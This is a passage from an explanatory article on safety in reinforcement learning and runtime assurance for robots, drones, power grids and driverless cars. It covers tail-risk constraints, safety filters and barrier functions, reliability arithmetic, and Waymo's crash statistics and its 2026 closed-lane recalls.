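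A robot that does almost nothing can still have high-cost episodes. One likely reason is that a robot that stops inside a hazard keeps adding cost until the episode ends. The results for SAC-Lagrangian on the level 2 goal task fit this explanation. Its return was zero, and its cost averaged 455 in the worst 10% of episodes but only about 6 in the other 90%.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards lie where the robot has to go. If so, a penalty strong enough to keep it out of the hazards would also keep it away from its goals.

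### Walking and running robots did better

The same researchers also tested four simulated walking or running robots, adding 1 to a robot's cost for every step above a speed limit. For these tests they built OQ-SAC, which penalizes the worst quarter of the costs it predicts. While collecting training data, OQ-SAC also steers the robot towards actions that might turn out better than expected.

The table gives the average return, followed by the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes.

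| Robot | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868, 0 | 3,255, 597 | 3,146, 581 |
| Hopper | 877, 1.0 | 1,164, 97 | 517, 18 |
| Ant | 2,656, 0.9 | 2,909, 6.1 | 171, 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617, 10.7 | 1,273, 6.8 | 551, 54 |

On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC's return was 12% lower than SAC-Lagrangian's, but it eliminated a tail of 597. It was tail-safe in every training run on three of the robots and in four of five runs on Walker2d. On four navigation tasks, OQ-SAC and the two older methods were never tail-safe, and none had an average return above 8.

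The success doesn't seem to depend on OQ-SAC's special features. In tests on two robots, every policy was still tail-safe after removing either the optimistic exploration or the focus on the worst predicted costs. On Hopper, both simpler versions also had a higher return than the full version. Even ordinary SAC-Lagrangian became tail-safe on HalfCheetah when trained with a budget of 10 and tested against 25, although its return was only 1,693 and this was a single run.

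### Are safe and productive episodes common enough?

Tetteh and Fleming argue that training can control the tail when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and productive. OQ-SAC's HalfCheetah policy stayed within budget in all 200 episodes, with a median return of 2,931. On the level 2 goal task, the safe episodes had almost no return. On the button task, some safe episodes had a high return, but only 7% of all episodes were safe.

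This description is useful, but it nearly restates the result, since a policy whose episodes are nearly all safe and productive will usually be tail-safe with a good return. Explaining the difference would require measuring something about the task before training and using it to predict the outcome.

They tried something like this by changing the number of hazards in the level 1 goal task, with one training run for each number.

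| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

More hazards generally made the tail worse, though the run with two hazards was an exception, and none of the five runs was tail-safe. With one hazard, 90% of episodes were safe and those had an average return of 28.0, but the run still wasn't tail-safe. All five runs used the same penalty for cost. A larger penalty might have made the one-hazard run tail-safe, as it was already close to the budget.

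Another possible explanation is that a speed limit is the same in every episode, so a robot that learns to run just below it is safe almost every time and loses little reward. A navigating robot has to recognize hazards in a new layout each episode. The study can't separate these explanations, because the tail was controlled in every locomotion task and in no navigation task.

### How strong is the negative result?

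Most of the results rest on three training runs or fewer, and each estimate of the tail uses ten episodes. All of the tasks were simulated. The tail-safe label is also lenient by the standards of critical systems. A policy with 99 episodes of zero cost and one episode of 250 would only just qualify, although that episode's cost is ten times the budget. By the rule of three, even a policy with no unsafe episodes in 100 could exceed the budget in 3% of episodes, which is 30,000 times the crash rate of policy B in the driving example.

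These weaknesses mostly make the successes less impressive. The failures are so large that a few more test episodes would hardly change them, but longer training might. Two other groups trained for longer on versions of the level 1 goal task. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of one group, whose method, ORAC, was the model for OQ-SAC.

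| | Tetteh and Fleming | McCarthy and colleagues | Chemingui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1 million | 5 million | 10 million |
| Cost budget per episode | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| Costly episodes | Worst 10% averaged 110 or more | Worst 25% averaged 10.0 | 98.7% of episodes within budget |
| Return | Close to zero under strict constraints | 7% below a method that limits average cost | About half of CPO's |

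ORAC cut the average cost of the worst 25% of episodes from 31.0 to its limit of 10.0 and lost hardly any return. On the harder button task, it slightly exceeded the limit, at 12.7, and lost almost a quarter of the return. So the tail in navigation can be controlled in at least some cases. The comparison is imperfect because the average cost of a worst quarter is easier to keep within a limit than that of a worst tenth, and because McCarthy and colleagues shortened the episodes to 400 steps and made each step cover more simulated time.

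CPO's results also suggest that training time matters. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests, its return was 2.9 after a million steps. In the tests by Chemingui and colleagues, its return after ten million steps was 19.2 in the episodes that stayed within budget. The settings may have differed in other ways, but results from a policy that has barely learned the task are poor evidence of how much return is lost by making it safe.

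Even when a safe and productive policy exists, training may not find it. McCarthy and colleagues show this in a small maze with two routes to the goal. The short route has a cost of 2, or 20 if a hidden guard is present, which happens in 15% of episodes. Its average cost is therefore 4.7, just under the limit of 5, while the long route always has a cost of 4. A method that limits average cost took the short route in all ten training runs. An older method that limits cost in the worst 5% of episodes found the long route in only six runs, and some of its policies got stuck and took neither route. ORAC found the long route in all ten.

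When the guard appeared in only 10% of episodes, the older method succeeded in three runs and ORAC in eight. The long route was still the right answer, but training produced it less often.

Reducing rare failures does sometimes seem to make a controller worse at its task. McCarthy and colleagues also trained policies to run a building's heating, cooling and battery through random power cuts. ORAC kept the worst 5% of months within the limit on temperature violations, which the average-cost method did not. But its penalty for drawing electricity from the grid more than doubled, from 606 to 1,299, and temperature violations during the power cuts fell by only about a tenth.

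### A small car that crashed less and drove faster

Avoiding the worst outcomes can also improve performance. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car to drive fast on a real outdoor course. Several networks each predicted a full distribution of future returns, and the policy maximized the CVaR of their combined predictions. If even one network predicted a possible rollover, the combined tail became worse, so the car avoided situations where the networks disagreed. Training began with a low speed limit, which was raised only as the predicted tail at higher speeds improved.

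With RACER, the car failed twice during training, compared with four times under a standard method that maximizes average return. Neither of RACER's failures happened above 2 metres per second, but two of the standard method's did. RACER's final policy was also 14% faster, at 3.32 metres per second. The difference in failures is weak evidence, however, because if both methods were equally likely to fail, RACER would do at least this well about a third of the time.

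The simulated tests are more convincing. On flat ground, RACER averaged 69 rollovers in 250,000 training steps, compared with 287 for the standard method, and its final speed was 16% higher. On bumpy ground, it averaged 100 rollovers, compared with 363 for the standard method, and was 9% faster.

A rollover ended the episode with no reward, so avoiding one also helped the car earn more reward. Stachowicz and Levine also suggest that rare, extreme losses distort the networks' predictions of ordinary driving. With fewer crashes in the data, the networks could predict returns more accurately and the policy improved.

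Optimizing roughly the worst 10% of outcomes gave a faster car than optimizing the average, but performance fell sharply when the researchers made it more cautious by focusing on the worst 5% or less. The failures occurred during training, and even RACER rolled over about once every 3,600 steps on flat ground. Stachowicz and Levine say they were not trying to provide the kind of safety constraint a full-size autonomous car would need.

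### Humanoids and drones with a limit on violations

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check each training update before applying it. Let $g$ be the change to the weights that PPO would make to increase reward. Let $V$ be the amount by which the policy exceeds its safety limit, so that $V$ is negative for a policy within the limit. Their method replaces $g$ with the closest change $\xi$ that satisfies

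$$aV + \nabla V^{\top}\xi + \frac{b}{2}\|\xi\|^2 \le 0,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. When $V$ is far below zero, most changes pass as they are. Near the limit, the change must not increase $V$, and above it, the change has to bring $V$ down.

They prove that if the first policy is within the limit, then with high probability no later policy exceeds it by more than a small margin. The margin depends on systematic errors in the estimates and on the number of episodes per update. For a random error $\epsilon$ and a probability $q$ that an update breaks the guarantee, the theorem requires at least

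$$N = \frac{2\ln(4/q)}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes when the safety score of an episode lies between −1 and 1. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $q = 10^{-6}$, that is about 300,000 episodes for every update. In the experiment on squatting, each update used about as many steps as 200 full episodes. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet this and some other conditions of the theory.

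The limit was loose, allowing the humanoid to break a safety rule in 10% of ten-second episodes and the drone in 5%. At 10%, the chance of at least one violation in a minute is 47%. Many of these violations would be harmless, such as the humanoid's hips dropping slightly too low in a squat.

Limiting this probability directly tended to stall learning. The researchers instead limited the expected number of unsafe steps per episode. For the humanoid the limit was 0.1, which is at least as strict as limiting the probability to 10%. But they also discounted later steps, which weakens the guarantee. With their discount factor of 0.99 and 500 steps per episode, their formula multiplies the 10% by about 30. The result is above 100%, so the guarantee places no limit on the probability.

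The method still worked well in simulation, where each task was trained five times. The humanoid learned to walk with far fewer violations than under PPO alone and with a similar reward. It also learned to squat and crawl within its height limits. In the squatting task, the method was safer than both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, with a higher reward than CPO and about the same reward as PPO-Lagrangian. PPO with a well-chosen penalty worked about equally well, but finding that penalty required trying several.

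They then ran the policies on a real Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone without further training. The humanoid performed its movements, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena. The paper doesn't report the number of trials or a failure rate for these tests, so they show that the policies can work outside the simulator but not how often the policies fail there.

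### Why the results differ

The drone result fits least well with the idea that navigation itself makes the tail uncontrollable. The drone had to reach changing targets among a varying number of obstacles, some moving towards it, which is much like the goal and button tasks. In simulation, its return was close to ordinary PPO's, and it had far fewer violations. It trained for about 790 million steps, while Tetteh and Fleming's navigating robots trained for a million.

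Training time could therefore plausibly explain much of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it. RACER needed only 250,000 simulated steps, and Tetteh and Fleming's running robots succeeded with a million or fewer. In those tasks, safe behaviour reduced reward only slightly or even increased it. A robot that must pass close to hazards to reach its goal needs to learn much finer distinctions, and heavy penalties early in training may stop it from exploring long enough to learn them.

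A direct test would be to train the same method on the same goal task for one, ten and a hundred million steps and compare the returns of the tail-safe policies. If the loss of return shrank with more training, most of it would come from incomplete learning. If it levelled off, the remaining loss would more likely be unavoidable for a safe policy in that task.

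## Safety filters and backup controllers during operation

More training may make a policy's failures rarer, but engineers can't conclude from it that none are left. They can instead assume that the policy will sometimes choose a dangerous action, and add a safety filter that checks each action before the machine carries it out and replaces the unsafe ones. They then have to show that the filter works, which can be much easier than showing that a neural network does, because a filter may be a short piece of ordinary code.

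### A monitor and a simple backup

The Simplex design, from the 1990s, pairs a high-performance controller with a simple backup that engineers can analyse by conventional methods. A monitor selects which one controls the system. For a delivery drone with a learned policy, the backup might only level the drone and hold it in place.

The difficult part is the timing. If the monitor waits until the drone is about to hit a wall, the backup has no room left to stop. Engineers therefore work out in advance the situations from which the backup can still recover. Each control cycle then goes as follows:

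1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the drone's situation one cycle later if it carries out that action.
3. If the backup could still recover from there, the drone carries out the action.
4. If not, the backup takes over. It can still recover, because the check in the previous cycle made sure of that.

If the drone starts in a recoverable situation and the predictions are right, it stays in a recoverable situation however bad the policy is, so the developer can retrain the policy without repeating this part of the safety argument.

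### What a backup adds to reliability

Suppose the policy needs rescue once per 1,000 hours, and the backup fails in one rescue per 1,000. If these failures are independent, the failure rate of the whole system is

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-6} \text{ per hour}.$$

Now suppose that the policy and the backup use the same camera, and that mud on the lens or some other shared cause defeats the backup in a further 1% of rescues. The rate becomes

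$$10^{-3} \times (0.001 + 0.01) = 1.1 \times 10^{-5} \text{ per hour},$$

which is 11 times higher. The fleet of 5,000 cars in the earlier example would have a failure about every two days instead of every 20. Making the backup ten times more reliable in other respects would hardly help, because the rate would only fall to $1.01 \times 10^{-5}$. Giving the backup its own sensor could help much more.

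Unnecessary interventions also add risk. If the monitor stops a car for no reason once per 100 hours, and one such stop in 10,000 causes a rear-end collision, that adds $10^{-6}$ collisions per hour.

A backup can greatly shorten testing, but only if developers stage rescues on purpose. By the rule of three, 3,000 rescues without a failure would show that the backup fails at most once in 1,000. At one rescue per 1,000 hours, waiting for those rescues in normal use would take three million hours, as long as demonstrating $10^{-6}$ failures per hour directly. Rescues staged on a dry track with a clean lens, however, would not test the backup against mud.

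Butler and Finelli showed why experiments can't settle whether failures are independent at such low rates. They considered three separately written programs that vote on each output, so that the system fails only if at least two programs fail on the same input. If each fails with probability $p$ and the failures are independent, the system fails with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3 \approx 3p^2.$$

With $p = 10^{-6}$ and one calculation per second, that is about $10^{-8}$ per hour. Without independence, the same three programs could fail together at any rate from zero to about 1% per hour. To find the actual rate, a tester has to measure how often two programs fail at once. Each such event is a failure of the whole system, so measuring this takes as long as testing the whole system.

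In one example, each program fails once per 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, the programs would fail together at a rate of about $10^{-10}$ per hour. If the true joint failure rate were $10^{-7}$ per hour, a test lasting 100 years would have only about an 8% chance of showing any joint failure. Engineers could easily conclude that the programs were independent and overstate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

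When researchers have been able to measure joint failures, they have found more than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than predicted. There were enough joint failures to count because the programs failed on about seven inputs in 10,000. An experiment of this kind can refute independence for unreliable programs, but very reliable programs would produce too few failures to confirm it.

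A neural network and a simple braking rule have less in common with each other than 27 programs written to the same specification do. A rule that brakes when the radar detects something close should not fail on the unusual coat that confuses a camera network. This is a good reason to build the two differently, but it doesn't establish how often they fail together, and they still share the brakes, the tyres and the weather. A cautious engineer would therefore make a pessimistic assumption about shared causes, such as that they defeat the backup in 1% of the cases where the policy needs rescue. If the policy needs rescue once per 1,000 hours, the estimated failure rate then cannot fall below $10^{-5}$ per hour, however good the backup is otherwise.

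### Simulating each action on a power grid

A shield simulates a proposed action before allowing it. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, built one for a simulated grid, where the main danger is an overloaded line. If such a line shuts down, its load shifts to other lines and may overload those too. Let $\rho_\ell$ be the load on line $\ell$ as a share of its limit, and let $f(s_t, a_t)$ be the simulated state of the grid one step after action $a_t$. The shield allows the action only if

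$$\max_\ell \rho_\ell\big(f(s_t, a_t)\big) \le 0.98.$$

Otherwise the controller does nothing in that step. The next table gives the average number of steps each controller survived, out of 200, and the average peak load.

| Controller | Normal operation | After a forced line outage |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 164, 0.92 | 50, 1.21 |
| Learned policy with shield | 188, 0.89 | 158, 1.14 |
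| Random actions with shield | 102, 0.96 | – |
| Two-level policy with shield | – | 200, 0.85 |

With the shield, the learned policy lasted three times as long after an outage. But the average peak load was still 14% over the limit, so the shield did not enforce it, although Malik describes safety as a "runtime invariant". A likely reason is that the controller does nothing after a veto, and doing nothing can also cause an overload on a grid that has just lost a line. Malik also acknowledges that looking one step ahead can miss overloads that take longer to develop.

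Random actions with a shield did worse than the learned policy without one, so a shield can't replace a competent policy. A two-level policy with a shield, which chooses broader goals for how the lines should be connected, performed best after an outage. The shield overruled it only once every four episodes on average, compared with almost 24 times per episode for the ordinary policy. The two-level policy itself probably accounts for most of the improvement, but Malik doesn't report an outage test of it without the shield.

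The controller survived all 20 of its outage episodes, which is consistent with a failure probability of up to 14%. On a larger grid, without forced outages, every version survived to the end, including the ordinary policy with no shield. On that grid, adding the shield to the two-level policy lowered the average peak load from 0.98 to 0.87.

### Control barrier functions and a braking car

Checking actions one at a time works when the controller has a short list of options. For steering or braking, where the options form a continuous range, a control barrier function can give all the allowed actions at once. It is a function $h(x)$ of the machine's state that measures the remaining safety margin, and the safe set is every state with $h(x) \ge 0$. The filter allows an action $u$ only if

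$$\frac{dh}{dt}(x, u) + \alpha\, h(x) \ge 0,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left, so it never falls below zero.

Suppose a car is travelling at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle at distance $d$, and can brake at up to $b$. It needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop, so its margin is the distance left over:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

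The distance shrinks at rate $v$, and the speed changes at the car's acceleration $a$, so $dh/dt = -v - va/b$. Putting this into the condition gives

$$a \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

For a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that can brake at 6 m/s², with $\alpha = 1$ per second, the limits are:

| Distance to obstacle | Margin $h$ | Highest allowed acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 m | 2 m/s² |
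| 50 m | 16.7 m | −1 m/s² |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | −4 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² (full braking) |

If the policy's proposed action is within the limit, the filter doesn't change it. Otherwise the filter substitutes the closest allowed action. If the policy proposed holding the car's speed 50 metres from the obstacle, the filter would make the car brake gently instead. With a larger $\alpha$, the car could drive normally for longer but would then have to brake harder.

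If the designer had used the distance $d$ alone as $h$, the condition would be $-v + \alpha d \ge 0$. The acceleration does not appear in this condition, so the filter would have nothing to adjust.

### A simulated backup that defines the safe set

The car's safe set follows from a formula for stopping distance. More complicated machines rarely have such a formula, and computing the largest safe set quickly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. Engineers can search for a barrier function, but Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that a system may be safe even if the search fails.

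Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by simulating the backup at every decision. They start with a small set of states near an equilibrium, such as hovering, and a simple controller that provably keeps the drone in that set. A learned backup policy is meant to bring the drone back to the set from elsewhere. A state belongs to a larger safe set if, in simulation, the backup reaches the small set within a fixed time $T$ without breaking a safety limit. The filter allows only actions that keep the drone in the larger set.

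The backup network does not need to be verified, because the simulation reveals any state from which it would fail, and the safe set excludes that state. A better backup makes the safe set larger, which gives the main policy more freedom. Yun and colleagues train the backup with a reward of $\beta^N$ for returning safely after $N$ steps and zero for breaking a limit. Because $\beta$ is slightly below 1, the backup learns to return quickly as well as safely.

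In the main test, a simulated drone had to follow a vertical loop that reached 3.5 metres, with a ceiling at 3 metres. Each method was trained ten times, and every resulting policy ran for 1,000 episodes.

| Method | Episodes below the ceiling | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| CPO (limits average cost) | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Large penalty in the reward | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Barrier function from a formula | 100% | 3.71 m |
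| Simulated backup, designed by hand | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Simulated backup, learned | 100% | 0.59 m |

The filter with the learned backup was as safe as the other filters and followed the loop much more closely. Near the ceiling, the learned backup could recover from 69% of the relevant states, compared with 36% for the hand-designed one. A record of 10,000 safe episodes would by itself show only that at most about one episode in 3,300 breaks the limit. The stronger claim depends on the proof, which assumes that the simulation matches the drone exactly. Yun and colleagues did not test the filter on a real drone.

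Removing the filter from a policy that had trained with it cut the share of safe episodes from 100% to zero, because the policy had learned to rely on the filter. Adding the filter only after training kept every episode safe, but the drone followed the loop 41% to 45% less accurately.

A policy that relies on its safety filter may need rescue on every flight rather than once per 1,000 hours. If it needed one rescue per hour and one in 1,000 rescues failed, the system would fail once per 1,000 hours, which is no better than the unfiltered policy in the first calculation.

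### Policies that can choose only safe actions

A designer can also do without the filter by giving the policy only safe options. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) let a learned policy choose among 81 conventional flight controllers, ten times a second. They collect the drone's errors in position, speed and so on in a list of numbers $z$, and measure their overall size with

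$$V(z) = z^{\top} P z.$$

The matrix $A_i$ describes how the errors change under controller $i$. The design requires a single pair of positive definite matrices $P$ and $Q$ such that, for all 81 controllers,

$$A_i^{\top} P + P A_i \preceq -Q.$$

Every controller therefore reduces the same $V$ whenever the errors are large compared with the demands of the planned path. So a drone that starts within a suitable limit on $V$ stays within it whichever controllers the policy chooses, even if the choice is random during training.

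The single $P$ is essential because switching between controllers can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable when used alone. One may increase the errors that another is reducing. In an earlier version, *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026), Tsai, Zahed and colleagues certified each controller with its own $P$, which shows only that each is stable when used alone.

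In simulation without disturbances, the learned policy reduced the hovering error by 18% compared with one fixed controller, from 13.3 to 10.9 millimetres. With sensor readings delayed by 60 milliseconds, the policy with the shared certificate stayed safe in all 200 runs, while a policy using 81 controllers that were individually stable but had no shared certificate stayed safe in only 2%. The missing certificate may not explain this difference, because the 81 controllers also covered a wider range of settings, including more aggressive ones. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, no policy stayed safe.

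The certificate assumes no delay, so it guarantees neither result. It also covers only how far the drone strays from its planned path, so it would not prevent a collision if that path led into a wall.

### Violation frequency and the chance of any violation

When engineers have no accurate model, they can set the safety margin from the controller's past prediction errors. Conformal methods do this without assuming a particular distribution for the errors. In *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) allow an action only if its predicted safety value exceeds a margin. The margin covers all but a share $\delta$ of past errors, and after each step the program adjusts that share:

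$$\delta_{k+1} = \delta_k + \gamma(\alpha - L_k).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target and $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustment. The loss $L_k$ is 0 if the latest error was within the margin and 1 if it exceeded the margin without causing a safety violation. If it did cause a violation, the loss is $1 + \beta c$, where $c$ is the severity of the violation and $\beta$ is a weight. A severe violation therefore widens the margin more than an excess error that causes no violation.

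Over a long run, the share of steps with a violation is at most $\alpha$, and the average severity per step is at most $\alpha/\beta$. In a simple simulated car task with $\alpha$ set to 1%, violations occurred in 0.30% of steps, compared with 0.89% for the standard method, which ignores severity.

A limit on the long-run frequency of violations is much weaker than a limit on the chance of any violation during a mission. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, so 0.30% is about 30 violations per run. A 1% limit allows 36 seconds of violations per hour, possibly all in one stretch. A frequency limit also doesn't rule out a catastrophe, because one violation in $T$ steps adds only $1/T$ to the frequency, and this approaches zero as the run gets longer. This kind of guarantee is suitable when occasional violations are tolerable, as when a room gets too warm, but not when a single violation could crash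 a drone.

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, does give a bound for a whole mission. The method forecasts traffic conditions, predicts a low estimate of the car's future clearance from other vehicles, and rejects manoeuvres that would leave too little. If no candidate passes, the car falls back on a cautious action such as braking in its lane. Suppose the forecast of conditions is wrong with probability $\alpha$, and the clearance at any one step is below its estimate with probability $q$. If the method looks $n$ steps ahead, then

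$$P(\text{any violation in } T \text{ steps}) \le \left\lceil \frac{T}{n} \right\rceil (\alpha + nq).$$

With $n = 10$, $\alpha = 0.001$ and $q = 0.0001$, the bound is 0.2% for ten steps. It reaches 100% after 5,000 steps, or about eight minutes at ten decisions a second, at which point it guarantees nothing. To meet the aviation requirement of $10^{-9}$ over ten hours, $\alpha + nq$ would have to be below $3 \times 10^{-14}$, which no realistic amount of data could establish.

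The measured results were much better than the bound might suggest. In simulated motorway merging with frequently changing traffic, the collision rate was 17.52% without a filter, 6.72% with a fixed safety rule and 0.21% with the full method. The average reward also rose slightly. But 0.21% is still about one collision in 480, so the study shows a large improvement on a poor controller and provides little evidence about very rare failures.

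### When the model or the sensors are wrong

A guarantee about a model applies to the real machine only as far as the model is accurate. Suppose the braking car is on a wet road and can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of the 6 m/s² used in the model. At the edge of the model's safe set, 33.3 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, it would hit the obstacle at 14 m/s even under full braking. On a dry road, braking a tenth of a second late from the same point would cause an impact at about 5 m/s.

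The usual remedy is to design for the worst case. A filter that assumes braking of 3 m/s² would be safe on both roads, but it would make the car allow twice the distance it needs to stop on the dry one. Samari and colleagues survey methods that derive guarantees from recorded data, without an explicit model. Some are statistical, so guaranteeing a very low failure probability again requires a very large sample. Others assume a known limit on how much the system's behaviour can change between similar situations.

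A better argument for filters is that engineers don't have to predict what the network will do in every situation, which nobody can do. They can instead measure things such as how hard the car brakes and how late its sensor readings arrive. This argument is convincing for brakes and delays, but less so for perception. The filter needs to know the distance to the obstacle, and in many cars another neural network estimates it. If that network misses a pedestrian, the filter calculates a large margin and does not intervene. Yun and colleagues leave limits based on perception to future work.

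### Too much caution, and nowhere safe to stop

Filters can also make a machine too cautious to be useful. In the drone test, the formula-based barrier function kept every flight below the ceiling, but the typical position error was larger than the loop. Much of this caution is avoidable. In a separate lane-keeping task, the learned backup had a typical sideways error of 0.53 metres, compared with 0.97 metres for a hand-designed backup, and both were safe in every episode. Some caution has to remain, because the drone could not have followed the part of the loop above the ceiling while staying below it.

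A filter is harder to design for a machine that has no safe state to fall back on. Instead of stopping the machine, the backup can bring it to a condition that a simple controller can maintain, such as hovering or steady flight. This gives more time, but a hovering drone still has to land before its battery runs out. The guarantee of Wu and colleagues similarly depends on some allowed action always being available, and they suggest emergency braking or hovering to ensure this.

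A power grid may have no such action. A sudden outage can overload a line before the controller acts, so the grid is already outside the safe set when the filter makes its next check. Operators can prepare by keeping enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any single line. In effect, they shrink the safe set so that the grid can still recover after one outage. The spare capacity costs money every day, and it may not be enough if two outages happen at once.

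Once a humanoid robot has slipped halfway down a staircase, every available action may end in a fall. A backup controller can then try to make the fall less harmful, for example by steering the robot away from people. Only the policy can keep the robot from slipping, so for such machines the policy has to be reliable.

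## What the record shows for cars, drones, robots and power grids

Cars have by far the most evidence from public use, because driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles. The evidence for drones, robots and power grids comes mostly from short trials and simulations. The taxi record also shows that a system can have an excellent average and still have a serious fault.

### Waymo on city streets

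Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, publishes its crash record next to an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, about 89% of them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Crashes avoided |
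|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 55 |

These figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault, and they count injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo car.

The human rates are less certain than Waymo's because people don't report every crash. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo does not adjust the figures for serious injuries this way.

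The reduction also varies a lot with the type of crash. At intersections, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes over this distance and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 169 and 88. Those 88 make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, though the data don't show how often the Waymo was the car in front.

*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports the overall result. Researchers examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. They found that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police. The second figure ranged by city from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

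The researchers had to judge which crashes a person would have reported, and they excluded most of the 736 they considered. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage. IIHS president David Harkey concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the current reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

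### What 271 million miles can show about deaths

Waymo's published percentages imply that three of its crashes caused a serious injury or a death. With three events in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is 2.9 per 100 million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas is about 21, so the record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers on city streets.

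Waymo's data can't yet support the same claim about deaths. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because, it says, it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. At most three of the crashes in its comparison were fatal, unless it was still waiting for a police report on another. The next table shows what each possible number of fatal crashes would imply, assuming one death per fatal crash.

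| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper limit, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

Kalra and Paddock used a human rate of 1.09, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing that Waymo's cars are no worse. That rate is a 2013 national figure that includes motorways and country roads. A rate for the streets where Waymo operates would be a fairer comparison.

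The distance needed depends heavily on how safe the cars are. Showing a 20% reduction in deaths would take 11 billion miles, about 40 times Waymo's record. But if Waymo's death rate were 82% below the human rate, as its rate of injury crashes is, its cars would have a 79% chance of driving 435 million miles with at most one death. That record would be enough to show that their death rate is below the human one. Waymo could therefore have good evidence about deaths fairly soon, if the reduction is that large and if it is reasonable to pool miles driven by different versions of the software.

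Pooling data across releases is a significant assumption. Waymo pools all its miles, arguing that splitting them by release would leave too few for each comparison and that recent versions account for a growing share. Safety researchers often combine data this way when they study a technology such as automatic braking. The combined data show how many crashes Waymo's cars have avoided so far, but Waymo relies on a separate internal review to judge the safety of the next release.

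Waymo also cites a simulation of human drivers' fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars avoid common human mistakes such as speeding, but a collection of human crashes can't include any that only a driverless car would cause.

### Repeated entries into closed freeway lanes

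In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction, a mistake that could kill a road worker. Waymo reported the spring events to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the autumn events, based on the later recall documents.

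| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo updated the software on every affected car, and began to resume freeway trips on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
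| November 6 | Waymo released another update to keep cars away from closed lanes |
| November 9 | Three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, California |
| November 11 | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo filed two recalls |

The day after the Route 101 incident, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then found that driverless freeway operation posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department's spokesperson said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the latest incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective actions for the May 18 incidents.

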